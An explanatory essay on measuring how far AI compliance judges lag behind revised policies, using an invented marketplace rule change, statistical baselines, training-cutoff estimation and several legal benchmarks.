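# Measuring how far an AI judge's standards lag behind revised policies

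## What it means for a judge to apply an outdated policy

An AI judge is a language model or trained classifier that decides whether something complies with a policy. It may review social media posts, product listings, expense claims or the output of another AI model, and its verdict is usually binary, such as allowed or prohibited. Policies often change after the judge's training has ended, and the judge may then keep returning the verdicts that the old rule required. Anyone relying on the judge needs to know how often this happens and how far behind it is. This is difficult to measure, mostly because a yes-or-no verdict shows very little about what produced it.

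### Judges, policies and training cutoffs

Many judges in use are classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers build one by collecting thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, labeling them under a policy, and training the classifier to reproduce the labels. The policy itself is not an input to the classifier, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. A language model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can instead take both the policy and the content as input and return a verdict with its reasoning. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this as a wider shift in content moderation, in which updating the judge is meant to require only editing the text in its prompt.

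Judges are also used outside moderation. OpenAI runs a judge of this type on the output of its image and video generators, and reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Other judges check compliance by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examined benchmarks in which a second model reads a written policy and the record of an agent's actions, and the benchmark treats that model's verdict as correct. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), safety evaluation at scale now depends almost entirely on such judges. An outdated judge can therefore distort the published scores of other systems as well as its own decisions.

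A judge's training data holds little or nothing after a certain date, its training cutoff, but policies keep changing. Large platforms check billions of items against hundreds of evolving policies, and when a policy is stored in a model's weights, each change typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training, as *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) reports. Some changes come without warning. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) counts 4,717 large upheavals in the rules of Reddit communities between 2011 and 2023, at a rising rate. A spike in early 2022 followed the Russia–Ukraine war rather than any decision by Reddit. Laws are also revised, and 55% of the Thai acts in *NitiBench+* (2026) amended or repealed existing statutes.

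### A marketplace with two revised rules

Until the end of February 2026, an invented online marketplace bans all used child car seats and allows e-bike batteries with or without a safety certificate. On 1 March 2026, a new version of its policy takes effect that allows used car seats under six years old and bans uncertified batteries. Replacing one version with the next is a revision, and this revision loosens the car seat rule and tightens the battery rule.

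| Listing | Old version | New version | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used car seat, four years old | Prohibited | Allowed | Changed |
| Used car seat, nine years old | Prohibited | Prohibited | Unchanged |
| Uncertified e-bike battery | Allowed | Prohibited | Changed |
| Certified e-bike battery | Allowed | Allowed | Unchanged |

A changed case is one whose correct verdict differs between the two versions of the policy. A verdict is stale if the judge reaches it by applying the version no longer in force. Only changed cases can reveal this, because an outdated judge and an up-to-date one agree on unchanged cases, such as the nine-year-old seat.

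### Lacking the new rule and failing to apply it

Suppose that in July 2026 the judge rejects the four-year-old seat. It may not have the new rule, because its training ended too early and nobody put the new text in its prompt. A trained classifier has this problem after every revision until someone retrains it. Or the new text may be in the prompt, but the judge applies the old standard anyway. Supplying the text fixes only the first problem.

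Alloula and colleagues offer a notation that helps here. They write the verdict of judge *j* on item *x* under policy *s* as

f(x | s) = g(h(x), s)

where *h* turns the item into a description (a used child seat, four years old) and *g* maps that description to a verdict under the policy. A judge that takes the seat to be fourteen years old has gone wrong in *h*. Applying the old ban is a fault in *g*, and their experiments suggest that judges with a changed safety policy in the prompt often keep to the standard they acquired in training.

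Legal question answering provides further evidence that a model can identify a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, drew on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after the Civil Code of 2021 replaced several older statutes. They gave nine models the facts of a case and asked which version of the law governed it. The models scored below 25% on cases under the older law, although in a separate quiz they matched provisions to the right version 88–100% of the time. These models favoured the newer law, whereas a lagging judge favours the older policy, and they were choosing legal provisions rather than returning compliance verdicts. Despite these differences, the same methodological caution applies to judges, since a quiz on whether a judge recognises the new rule is a poor substitute for examining its verdicts.

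A late training cutoff also doesn't guarantee that the judge applies the revised policy. Nicolaysen's benchmark of Norwegian legal values, described later in this section, gives the stated training cutoff as 31 January 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, so only Opus 5.5 could have had the marketplace's new policy in its training data.

A model can apply an old rule even when it was trained after the rule changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law. They scored 80–100% on two groups of cases about settled doctrine, but 50–70% on ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments. The amendment came years before the training cutoff of GPT-5.2, one of the three chatbots. However, ten cases is a small sample, the cases may have been harder for other reasons, and the study does not identify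 the cause of the lower scores.

### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Most revisions touch a small share of what a judge sees. Take 1,000 marketplace listings, of which 950 are unchanged cases and 50 are changed cases. The judge is right on 96% of the unchanged cases, which makes 912, and on 2 of the 50 changed ones:

(912 + 2) / 1,000 = 91.4%

A fully up-to-date judge of the same general quality would score 96%. So almost completely failing to apply the new policy lowers the score by 4.6 percentage points, which an evaluator could easily attribute to a slightly harder sample. A judge that was right on about 91.4% of both groups would have the same overall score but no problem with the revision.

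If *c* is the share of changed cases, overall accuracy is (1 − c) times the accuracy on unchanged cases plus c times the accuracy on changed cases, so the revision can lower it by at most c, which is often small. *NitiBench+* reports that 2.3% of the citations in an earlier benchmark by the same team, built on the Thai statutes of 2024, were outdated two years later, including the one on the marriage age. If each citation corresponded to one question, a model that missed every amendment would lose at most 2.3 points. With the old answer key it would lose nothing, because the key would count the outdated answers as correct.

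Medical imaging has the same problem, called hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) showed that overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a small subset of cases because larger subsets dominate the figure. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

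In *Case as Judge*, a moderation study from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 posts with four risk levels and a policy revision that changed the correct label of 10,000 of them. After the revision, a fine-tuned model's average recall (the share of posts at each risk level that the model labels correctly, averaged over the levels) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The main results do not separate changed from unchanged posts, so they don't show whether recall fell sharply on the changed posts or slightly on all posts. These two problems would call for different repairs. If recall on the unchanged posts stayed the same, recall on the changed posts must have fallen by about 55 points. This estimate is crude because it treats an average over risk levels as plain accuracy.

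### Why one wrong verdict cannot identify the cause

Separating the two groups is necessary, but it does not show why the judge was wrong. When only two verdicts are possible, any wrong verdict on a changed case matches the old rule's verdict. The judge that rejects the four-year-old seat may have applied the old ban, but it may also have misread the age in the listing or made a random error of the kind it makes on all listings. Errors that would occur at the same rate without any revision are ordinary errors, and on a single changed case they cannot be distinguished from stale verdicts.

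Outdated answers are easier to distinguish from other wrong answers when a question has many possible answers. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on a stated date, and compared each answer with the dated history of the provision. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct value on 46.7% of 880 questions, an outdated value on 6.5%, and some other wrong value on 46.4%. A follow-up, *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026), included Google's Gemma 4 and used 503 questions, all of them changed cases, meaning that the preceding value differed from the correct one. Gemma 4 gave 26 outdated values and 419 other wrong ones, so counting every wrong answer as outdated would have overstated the problem about seventeenfold. These models were recalling figures unaided, and a judge's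 errors may well be distributed quite differently. Still, the results show that a wrong answer on a changed case can't be assumed to be outdated.

The judge's confidence is also little help in telling whether it is applying an outdated policy. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about office-holders, coaches and company owners, where a dated history again distinguishes a former holder from an invented name. Across six models with knowledge cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency did about as well as chance at detecting which facts had changed since the cutoff.

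Correct verdicts are also ambiguous, because a judge can allow the four-year-old seat by applying the new rule or by misapplying the old one.

### What a group of verdicts can show

Each possible cause would produce a different score across many changed cases. Suppose the judge's ordinary error rate is 4%, as on the unchanged listings. If it applies the new rule, it should get about 48 of the 50 changed cases right. If it guesses randomly, it should get about 25. If it applies the old rule throughout, it is right only when an error leads it to the new verdict, so it should get about 2, as the judge in the example did.

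Guessing rarely produces scores far below or far above chance. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, uses the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials) to set a threshold below which guessing is no longer a plausible explanation and there may be a systematic error. For 50 two-way verdicts, guessing produces 18 or fewer correct answers about 3% of the time, and 2 or fewer about once in a trillion. With only ten changed cases, the score would have to fall to 1 to be as unlikely from guessing as 18 or fewer out of 50.

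Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who feign memory loss or poor eyesight. Somebody who cannot tell the answers apart scores near 50%, while somebody who recognises the right answer and avoids it scores lower. But Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, point out that many feigners avoid detection by deliberately randomising their answers. A judge that scores near chance may also still be applying an outdated rule. Suppose 25 of the changed cases involve car seats and 25 involve batteries, and the judge has adopted only the new battery rule. It gets about 24 battery cases and 1 car seat case right, for a total of 25, which is the score expected from guessing. Scoring each rule separately would reveal this.

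The 50% baseline also depends on testing both cases where the policy was loosened and cases where it was tightened. A judge that prohibits everything would score zero on a test made up only of car seats whose verdict changed, even if it had never learned the old ban. General caution about second-hand safety equipment would have a similar effect. Neither explains a judge that also lets uncertified batteries through. When a judge is too strict where the policy was loosened and too lenient where it was tightened, by far the most natural explanation is that it is applying the old policy.

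*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 questions about German law amended after their cutoffs. One question asks whether a tenant may object by email to a termination, which the law has allowed only since January 2025. Without access to the statutes, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions, while guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 50%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached 24%, but it declined to answer 22 times and was right on about 30% of the questions it answered. Both models are now several generations old, they were answering questions rather than judging compliance, and not every question was strictly yes-or-no. The separate marks for reasoning are perhaps more informative. GPT-5.1 earned full marks for applying the right version of the law on only 14% of the questions, so many of its correct outcomes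 did not rest on the amended rule.

A score below chance is good evidence that some verdicts in the group follow an outdated rule, but it does not show which ones. Estimating how many do requires a formula that combines the score on changed cases with the judge's ordinary error rate.

### Contested cases and the order of work

Each changed case so far has had one correct verdict, but sometimes the new rule is open to more than one reading. Suppose a car seat left the factory in February 2020, a shop first sold it in June 2021, and its owner lists it in April 2026. The seat is prohibited if its age is counted from manufacture, which makes it over six years old, but allowed if its age is counted from first sale, which makes it under five. A judge that rejects it gives the old rule's verdict, but may have applied a reasonable reading of the new rule. When informed experts disagree in this way,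 the case is contested and should not count as evidence that the judge is applying an outdated rule. Weng and colleagues make a similar distinction in their tests of judges for AI agents. They treat an item as ambiguous when its human labels differ between a strict and a lenient standard, and analyse unstable verdicts on ambiguous items separately from those on clear items.

To measure the lag, an evaluator starts with revisions that took effect after the judge's training cutoff. The evaluator writes changed and unchanged cases for each revision, and experts decide the correct verdicts and set contested cases aside. The evaluator then runs the judge several times with and without the new text to measure its jitter, the rate at which verdicts change when the identical prompt runs again. A revision that alters only the wording provides another check. From the error rates on changed and unchanged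 cases, the evaluator estimates the staleness share, the proportion of changed cases on which the judge applies the old rule, and then works out how many versions and months behind the judge is. The evaluator has to repeat the test for each new revision or model.

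## Choosing rule changes that postdate the judge's training

A revision can show that a judge is outdated only if the judge learned the old rule in training and could not have learned the new one. An evaluator choosing revisions therefore needs to know when the judge's training data ended and when the new rule first became public. Developers and rule-makers publish dates for both, but for this purpose those dates can be off by months, and occasionally years.

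### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually state a single training cutoff for a model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate effective cutoff for each resource in the training data, such as Wikipedia or a country's tax code. A resource's effective cutoff is the date of the version that the model matches most closely. In the paper's example, someone takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model has learned the 2022 tax code.

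"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" estimates a model's effective cutoff from perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text and is lowest for texts close to those in its training data. The method takes a version of each of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and averages the model's perplexity by month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, the method gave March 2020. For the RedPajama models, it gave mid-2019, although their training data included a copy from March 2023.

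Old copies caused the difference. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajama data were versions from before 2023, because even recent web crawls contain many outdated copies, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. The same probably happens to policies. The marketplace's old ban on car seats would remain in seller guides, forum answers and archived help pages long after the marketplace replaced its page. If a judge's training ended shortly after the revision, its data would contain many more copies of the old rule than of the new one.

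An evaluator with access to a judge's token probabilities could apply this method to archived versions of a policy, but a single policy contains little text. Cheng and colleagues got consistent estimates from 100 or more documents per month and less consistent ones from 50. The method suits a statute book or a large collection of guidelines better than one page of rules.

Many hosted models do not expose token probabilities, so evaluators estimate their training cutoffs from their answers. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) uses 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events between 2021 and 2025, about seven per week. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches for dates when the average score drops sharply. *Re-Search* (2026) cites a separate audit of this kind of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model.

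| Model | Stated cutoff | Date estimated from answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
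| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About May 2025 | July 2025 | *Re-Search* |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell in two steps, from 1.25 on events before February 2023 to 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 on later events. A rule that changed in 2024 falls in the middle period, where the model's knowledge was patchy.

An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one does little harm to the choice of revisions. GPT-OSS-120B, from the same family as the gpt-oss-safeguard judge, had little knowledge of events after September 2023, but a revision from 2025 would still be new to it. An effective cutoff later than the stated one is worse. An evaluator who relied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stated cutoff would treat a revision from June 2025 as unseen, although the model may well have been trained on it.

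Cutoff dates estimated from a model's answers can also be too early. Anthropic publishes two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for general and reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the full training data. *FinCutBench* (2026) compares these with its own estimate from financial questions, which matches the February date, so a test of this kind can miss five months of training data. For Qwen3.5-4B, the benchmark found no significant decline between January 2023 and March 2026, so it could not estimate a date.

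The chosen cutoff date also affects which errors count as outdated. Elbadry and colleagues assign each model a single cutoff and classify facts by whether they changed after it. They use December 2023 for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Pęzik and colleagues estimate October 2023 for the Llama 3.1 models. If a company changed hands in November 2023, the model should know the new owner under the December cutoff but could not under the October one.

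### Judges that change after release

The safest choice is a revision published after the model's release date, not just after its stated training cutoff. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a stated cutoff may cover only the main phase of training, and user feedback collected later can leak small amounts of newer information. The actual cutoff may therefore be a few months later than the stated one. Most providers don't change a model's weights after release, and in that case its training cannot have included a later revision.

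With open-weight models the evaluator can be sure of this, because the downloaded file does not change. It is harder to be sure with hosted models, because a provider can add newer facts without retraining by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. *OracleProto* (2026) adds that even with web browsing switched off, an evaluator cannot detect hidden caches or retrieval software between the request and the model. Only evidence from the provider could exclude them.

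Evaluators can reduce this risk by requesting a dated model version, where the provider offers one, and recording the date of every run. They can also prepare a few questions about events after the release date and ask them at the start and end of the test. If the judge begins to answer them correctly, something in the system has changed, and the evaluator should not pool verdicts from before and after the change.

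Using the release date excludes some revisions made after the training cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, four months after its stated cutoff, so the test would leave out any rule that changed in those months. That loss seems acceptable when revisions are plentiful. When they are scarce, the evaluator can keep the revisions made between the two dates and report their results separately.

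For a classifier trained to reproduce human labels, the relevant date is that of the policy version the annotators used. The developer's labelling records are more useful for finding that date than any test of general knowledge. A language model fine-tuned as a judge has both a training cutoff from its base model and a policy date from its labels, so a suitable revision has to be later than both.

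### Testing recall of the old and new rules

Asking a judge for its training cutoff does not work. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before its stated cutoff, and Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early. Claims about individual facts also need checking, so *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) measures both whether the model claims to know each of 2,226 facts and whether it answers correctly.

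It is better to ask the judge about the rules themselves, with no policy text in the prompt. For the marketplace, the evaluator could ask which used car seats a seller was allowed to list in January 2026 and which in April 2026. If the judge describes a complete ban for both dates, this revision is a good one to test it on. If it mentions a six-year limit, it has very likely learned the new rule, because the number is hard to guess. If it cannot describe either rule, its verdicts on car seats probably come from general caution or guesswork, so its errors on this revision would be weak evidence of lag.

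Open questions work better here than yes-or-no ones, where a guess would match the new rule half the time. Phrasing each question in several ways also helps, because a model may recall a rule under one wording and miss it under another.

A recall test can disqualify a revision if the judge knows the new rule, but failure to recall the rule does not prove that the judge never saw it. Pęzik and colleagues note that models may decline to answer questions about events after a declared cutoff even when their training data covers those events. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after December 2024. The study of Chinese civil judgments also showed that recalling a rule does not mean a judge will apply it, so recall questions are useful for choosing revisions but not for measuring lag.

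### Draft, announcement and effective dates

A rule-maker may publish a draft, then announce the final text weeks or months before it takes effect. The correct verdict changes on the effective date, but the new rule can enter training data as soon as the first draft appears. Suppose the marketplace had published its car seat rule for comment in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a stated training cutoff of 31 January 2026, could have learned the six-year limit before the rule took effect on 1 March. An evaluator should therefore compare the judge's training cutoff with the date the revision first became public, including through press reports.

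If a leaked draft helps the judge reach correct verdicts, the evaluator will underestimate how far the judge lags on rules it has never seen. A draft that differs from the final text can instead lead the judge into errors that are hard to trace to the draft. If the draft had set the limit at eight years, for example, a judge that learned it might allow a seat that is seven years old. Both the old ban and the final six-year limit prohibit that seat, so the mistake would appear on a case whose correct verdict hadn't changed and would look like an ordinary error.

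A case decided after a new rule takes effect may still fall under the old one. Some Thai decisions in *NitiBench+* cite laws that the legislature had already repealed, because courts apply the law in force when the facts occurred. The marketplace would need to decide whether a listing posted in February and reviewed in March falls under the old policy or the new one.

Whether a rule change applies to earlier events can remain unsettled for years. A 2018 amendment to India's Specific Relief Act moved courts from having discretion to order performance of a contract towards having a duty to order it, with exceptions. As *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* recounts, the Supreme Court held in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in late 2024. Which version of the law governs a contract signed in 2015 would therefore be contested, whatever the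 AI judge's training cutoff. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by placing every relevant fact after the change's effective date.

### The German statute benchmark

Prior and colleagues applied this kind of selection to real German amendments. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past statute texts, so they used buzer.de, a private website that publishes unofficial versions with their effective dates. They drew on six statutes, covering civil law, criminal procedure, general tax law, income tax, building and commerce.

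Their software randomly picked a provision with a version that took effect after 1 November 2024, the cutoff they set for both models in the test, and paired that version with the one immediately before it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview then classified the change as substantive if it altered matters such as rights, obligations, deadlines, amounts or jurisdiction. For substantive changes, Gemini wrote a short case with facts dated after the cutoff and an answer that depended on the new version.

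In the tenancy example, a landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025 and the tenant objects by email ten days later. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it lacks a handwritten signature. The landlord would have been right until the end of 2024, because the Civil Code required written form. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only text form, which an email satisfies. The case works well because the same email leads to opposite outcomes under the two versions.

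Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 generated questions of all types and kept 312, or 45%. In some of the rejected questions, the model had classified an editorial change as substantive. Others combined several independent issues, contained legal errors, or had the same outcome under both versions. Editorial changes and identical outcomes are particularly harmful for measuring lag because they put unchanged cases among the changed ones. An outdated judge gets these cases right and so appears more current than it is.

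Of the 312 accepted questions, 115 concern amendments after the cutoff. The other 197 test for the opposite mistake, applying current law to older facts. In one, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking an available judge, which the law did not allow until August 2017. Prior and colleagues also count 39 of the 312 as duplicates, which cover the same amendment as another question but with different facts. The benchmark therefore covers fewer amendments than it has questions, and errors on duplicates are unlikely to be independent.

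*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) supports the cutoff for GPT-5.1 with Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts. The model's error rose by about 0.13 for questions after September 2024. Human forecasters scored almost the same before and after the models' cutoffs, at 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were not much harder. But Prior and colleagues selected amendments by the date they took effect. The tenancy rule took effect only two months after their cutoff, and a bill usually spends longer than that in parliament, so the new wording was probably public before the cutoff, when training data could still include it.

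The table shows the share of the 115 questions on which ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each earned full marks. Each model was tested without sources, with web search, and with two kinds of date-filtered retrieval. In the filtered settings, software extracts the date from the question and excludes every version of the law not in force on that date. It then gives the model provisions chosen either by text similarity or from the statute's table of contents.

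| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Date filter, text similarity | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |
| Date filter, table of contents | 83% | 73% | 83% | 71% |

Both models reached the right outcome on 83–87% of the questions when they had the correct text, so their low scores without sources had little to do with the difficulty of the cases. Web search helped Claude much more than ChatGPT, but both models scored far lower with it than with filtered retrieval. An evaluator who wants to test a judge without the new rule has to disable search, because search may supply the current text in some cases and not in others.

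### How far scores below 50% show use of the old law

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% means 46 correct outcomes out of 115. If every question had two possible answers, guessing would produce a score this low about 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the old law influenced some answers, but the two-answer assumption may not hold. Prior and colleagues describe only "many" legal questions as binary, and the amendments they sought included changes to deadlines, percentages and amounts.

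Let *q* be the share of questions with so many possible answers that a guess would almost never be right. The expected score from guessing is then

0.5 × (1 − q)

If a fifth of the questions were of this kind, guessing would yield 40%, which is what ChatGPT-5.1 scored. We therefore can't conclude from its outcome score alone that it applied the old law.

Claude Sonnet 3.7's 22 refusals counted as incorrect, although the prompt told it to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to return a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. In this setting, no texts were provided. Claude scored 30% on the 93 questions it did answer. If those questions all had two possible answers, guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 10,000 tests. About two-fifths of them would have to be open-ended for guessing to explain the score. Claude may also have refused the questions it found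 hardest, in which case 30% overstates how well it would have done on the full set.

Prior and colleagues conclude that the models mostly applied superseded provisions with confidence. The low marks for applying the right version are consistent with this but do not establish it, because an answer can also miss full marks by relying on the wrong provision altogether. ChatGPT-5.1 identified the complete legal basis in only 3% of its answers.

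Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, assigned these marks. A legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers and agreed well with the model on outcomes (kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Across all criteria, agreement was 0.73–0.81 for answers with filtered retrieval, but only 0.59–0.64 for answers without sources or with web search. The marks are therefore least reliable in the settings that matter most for measuring lag.

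A more direct measure would count the answers that match the outcome under the old law. The benchmark seems to make this possible, since the reference answer in the tenancy example explains how the case would have ended before 2025. A judge's two-way verdicts don't show whether it applied the old policy, so the evaluator would need to compare its stated reasons with the old text. The 50% baseline, however, suits a judge with two possible verdicts better than it suits these legal questions.

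### Which amendments are worth testing

*NitiBench+* kept the editorial amendments that the German reviewers discarded, and its results show why the distinction matters. The benchmark contains 1,670 items from Thai court decisions. In one experiment, 13 open-weight models received the provisions the court had relied on, first as they stood at the time of the decision and then as they stood on 1 September 2026. Three language models scored each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai bar examination rubric, and the median was used as the final score.

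| What happened to the law after the decision | Items | Points lost by reading the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Change of wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Change of the rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

The 95% interval for wording-only amendments runs from a loss of 0.03 points to a gain of 0.03, so any average effect must be very small. Including such amendments would dilute the measured effect. Averaged over both kinds of amendment, the loss was only 0.25 points.

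The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. *NitiBench+* measures the distance between an old text *a* and a new text *b* as

d(a, b) = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

where *T* is the set of three-character sequences in a text. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a distance of 1. Rule changes cost 0.21 points when the distance was below the median and 0.54 when it was above, while changes of wording cost almost nothing at either size. In one example, an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with a reference to section 115 alone. This small edit removed a buyer's protection. Another amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after divorce, and the equal shares stayed the same. An evaluator who picks revisions with a text-comparison tool could easily choose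 the second and overlook the first.

Someone therefore has to read each change and decide whether it affects the rule. *NitiBench+* is inconsistent about who did this. According to its main text and an appendix, the authors labelled the changes by hand, but the caption to the results attributes the labels to "the judge", which elsewhere in the paper means the language models that score answers. The paper gives no figure for agreement between labellers. The contrast between 0.45 and zero depends entirely on these labels, so it would be worth having a second person label a sample without seeing the scores.

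These results apply only partly to lagging judges. The models read the wrong text in the prompt, and it was the newer version, whereas a lagging judge follows an older rule learned in training. For repealed laws there was no current text to supply, so the loss of 0.79 points reflects missing law, not the continued use of an abolished rule. The wrong version also affected the reasoning more than the outcome. On amended items, 57.6% of answers agreed with the court when the models read the current text, and 59.2% when they read the text in force at the time.

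The difference of 1.6 percentage points is far smaller than the 43 points or more that separated the German models' scores with and without the current law. How the questions were selected probably explains much of this disparity. The German reviewers removed questions with the same outcome under both versions of the law, whereas *NitiBench+* includes amendments that changed the relevant rule without necessarily reversing the court's decision. An evaluator of a judge that returns only verdicts should keep only revisions that can reverse a verdict, as the German reviewers did.

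Existing legal benchmarks offer little ready-made material. *NitiBench+* includes an audit, completed in October 2026, of 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, at least in part, but only 10 date every item and only 9 fully identify the version of the statute. *NitiBench+* concludes that none grades a model on the version it applies. That seems slightly too strong, because the German benchmark, which is among the 53, has a separate mark for the version applied.

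### Revisions older than the training cutoff

A model can also give outdated answers about rules revised before its training cutoff, as the lower scores on India's 2018 amendment in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* suggest. The paper proposes, but cannot confirm, that decades of older judgments outweigh a recent statute in the training data, which it calls precedent overfitting. This explanation would fit what Cheng and colleagues found about old copies of Wikipedia.

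The evidence is thin. The amendment cases are the last of six groups of ten, and ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI got 7, 6 and 5 of them right. Each system got only one more right in the preceding group, on damages and contract terms, and scores had already declined over the earlier groups, which contain established doctrine. One of the ten amendment cases is a control that does not involve the amendment.

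The systems' training is also hard to date. Perplexity searches the web while answering, and the researchers reached Meta AI through WhatsApp, which did not show the model version. Only ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had an identifiable model with a training cutoff. The one prompt that the study prints in full asks about the position "under the amended Specific Relief Act", which reveals that the law has changed. Perplexity got the new rule wrong in that case, inventing a seven-day period where the amended Act requires at least 30 days' notice, but this error is not evidence that it relied on the old rule.

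Evaluators should still include some revisions from before the cutoff, as a separate group. If a judge applies the old rule there too, waiting for a model with more recent training data may not solve the problem.

### Real and invented revisions

When a real rule is amended, the judge may have learned the old version from thousands of documents, including examples of the rule and disputes about it. An evaluator can hardly reproduce that exposure with an invented rule. Real revisions also contain the kinds of exceptions and awkward wording that a judge will encounter in use.

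Few rule changes come after any recent training cutoff. Prior and colleagues wanted to include questions that combined several provisions, but too few provisions had changed since November 2024. An earlier Thai benchmark by the *NitiBench+* team used only tax rulings that still matched the current law, which left it with 50 questions. Changes also stop being usable when a newer model's cutoff falls after them. The 115 German questions no longer test unseen law for Claude Opus 5.5, whose stated training cutoff is 30 June 2026. Anyone testing that model in December 2026 has at most about five months of new amendments to choose from.

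Invented policy changes avoid both scarcity and leakage, but a judge can learn them only from the prompt, so they cannot show whether a judge without the new text is out of date. A useful compromise is to keep a real old rule and invent only its replacement. For example, an evaluator could replace the marketplace's car seat ban with a limit of five years and two months, which no judge could have seen in training. The evaluator would have to put the new limit in the prompt, and could then check whether the judge follows it or applies the ban it learned.

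## Writing test cases whose correct verdict depends on the policy version

After choosing a revision, the evaluator writes cases on which the old and new versions of the policy require opposite verdicts. Each case and the two versions form a rule pair, the basic unit of the test. Because the case stays the same, a judge that considers only the case can't get both verdicts right.

### Building a rule pair

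The evaluator starts from the clause that changed and looks for a case whose correct verdict differs between the two versions. For the marketplace's car seat rule, any used seat under six years old works. The listing should state every fact that either version depends on, such as the seat's age. It must also comply with every other clause. If both versions ban recalled products and the seat has been recalled, the correct verdict is the same under both, so the case can't show which version the judge applied.

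The two policy versions should differ in only one clause. Real revisions often change several clauses at once, as the marketplace's did with car seats and batteries. In that case, the evaluator can write an intermediate version with the new car seat rule and the old battery rule. Nobody enforced this version, so it is only suitable for tests that put the policy in the prompt.

Finally, someone who did not write the case applies each version to it, and the pair is usable only if the two verdicts differ. Reviewers of the German statute benchmark rejected more than half of its generated questions, for reasons that included identical outcomes under both versions. It also helps to start with clear cases. The verdict on a seat aged five years and eleven months changes between versions just as it does for a four-year-old seat, but the older seat also tests the judge's arithmetic.

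*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba's paper on its judge, describes three kinds of edit for creating such pairs for training: adding a rule, widening an existing one and narrowing it. *SingGuard* (2026), Ant Group's paper on its judge, also describes adding exemptions, changing the evidence or intent that a rule requires, and changing which rule takes priority. The table applies most of these edits to the marketplace.

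| Edit | Example | Changed case | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | Ban uncertified e-bike batteries | Uncertified e-bike battery | Allowed, then prohibited |
| Widen a rule | Extend that ban to e-scooter batteries | Uncertified e-scooter battery | Allowed, then prohibited |
| Narrow a rule | Limit the car seat ban to seats aged six or over | Four-year-old seat | Prohibited, then allowed |
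| Add an exemption | Allow older seats sold for spare parts | Nine-year-old seat sold for parts | Prohibited, then allowed |
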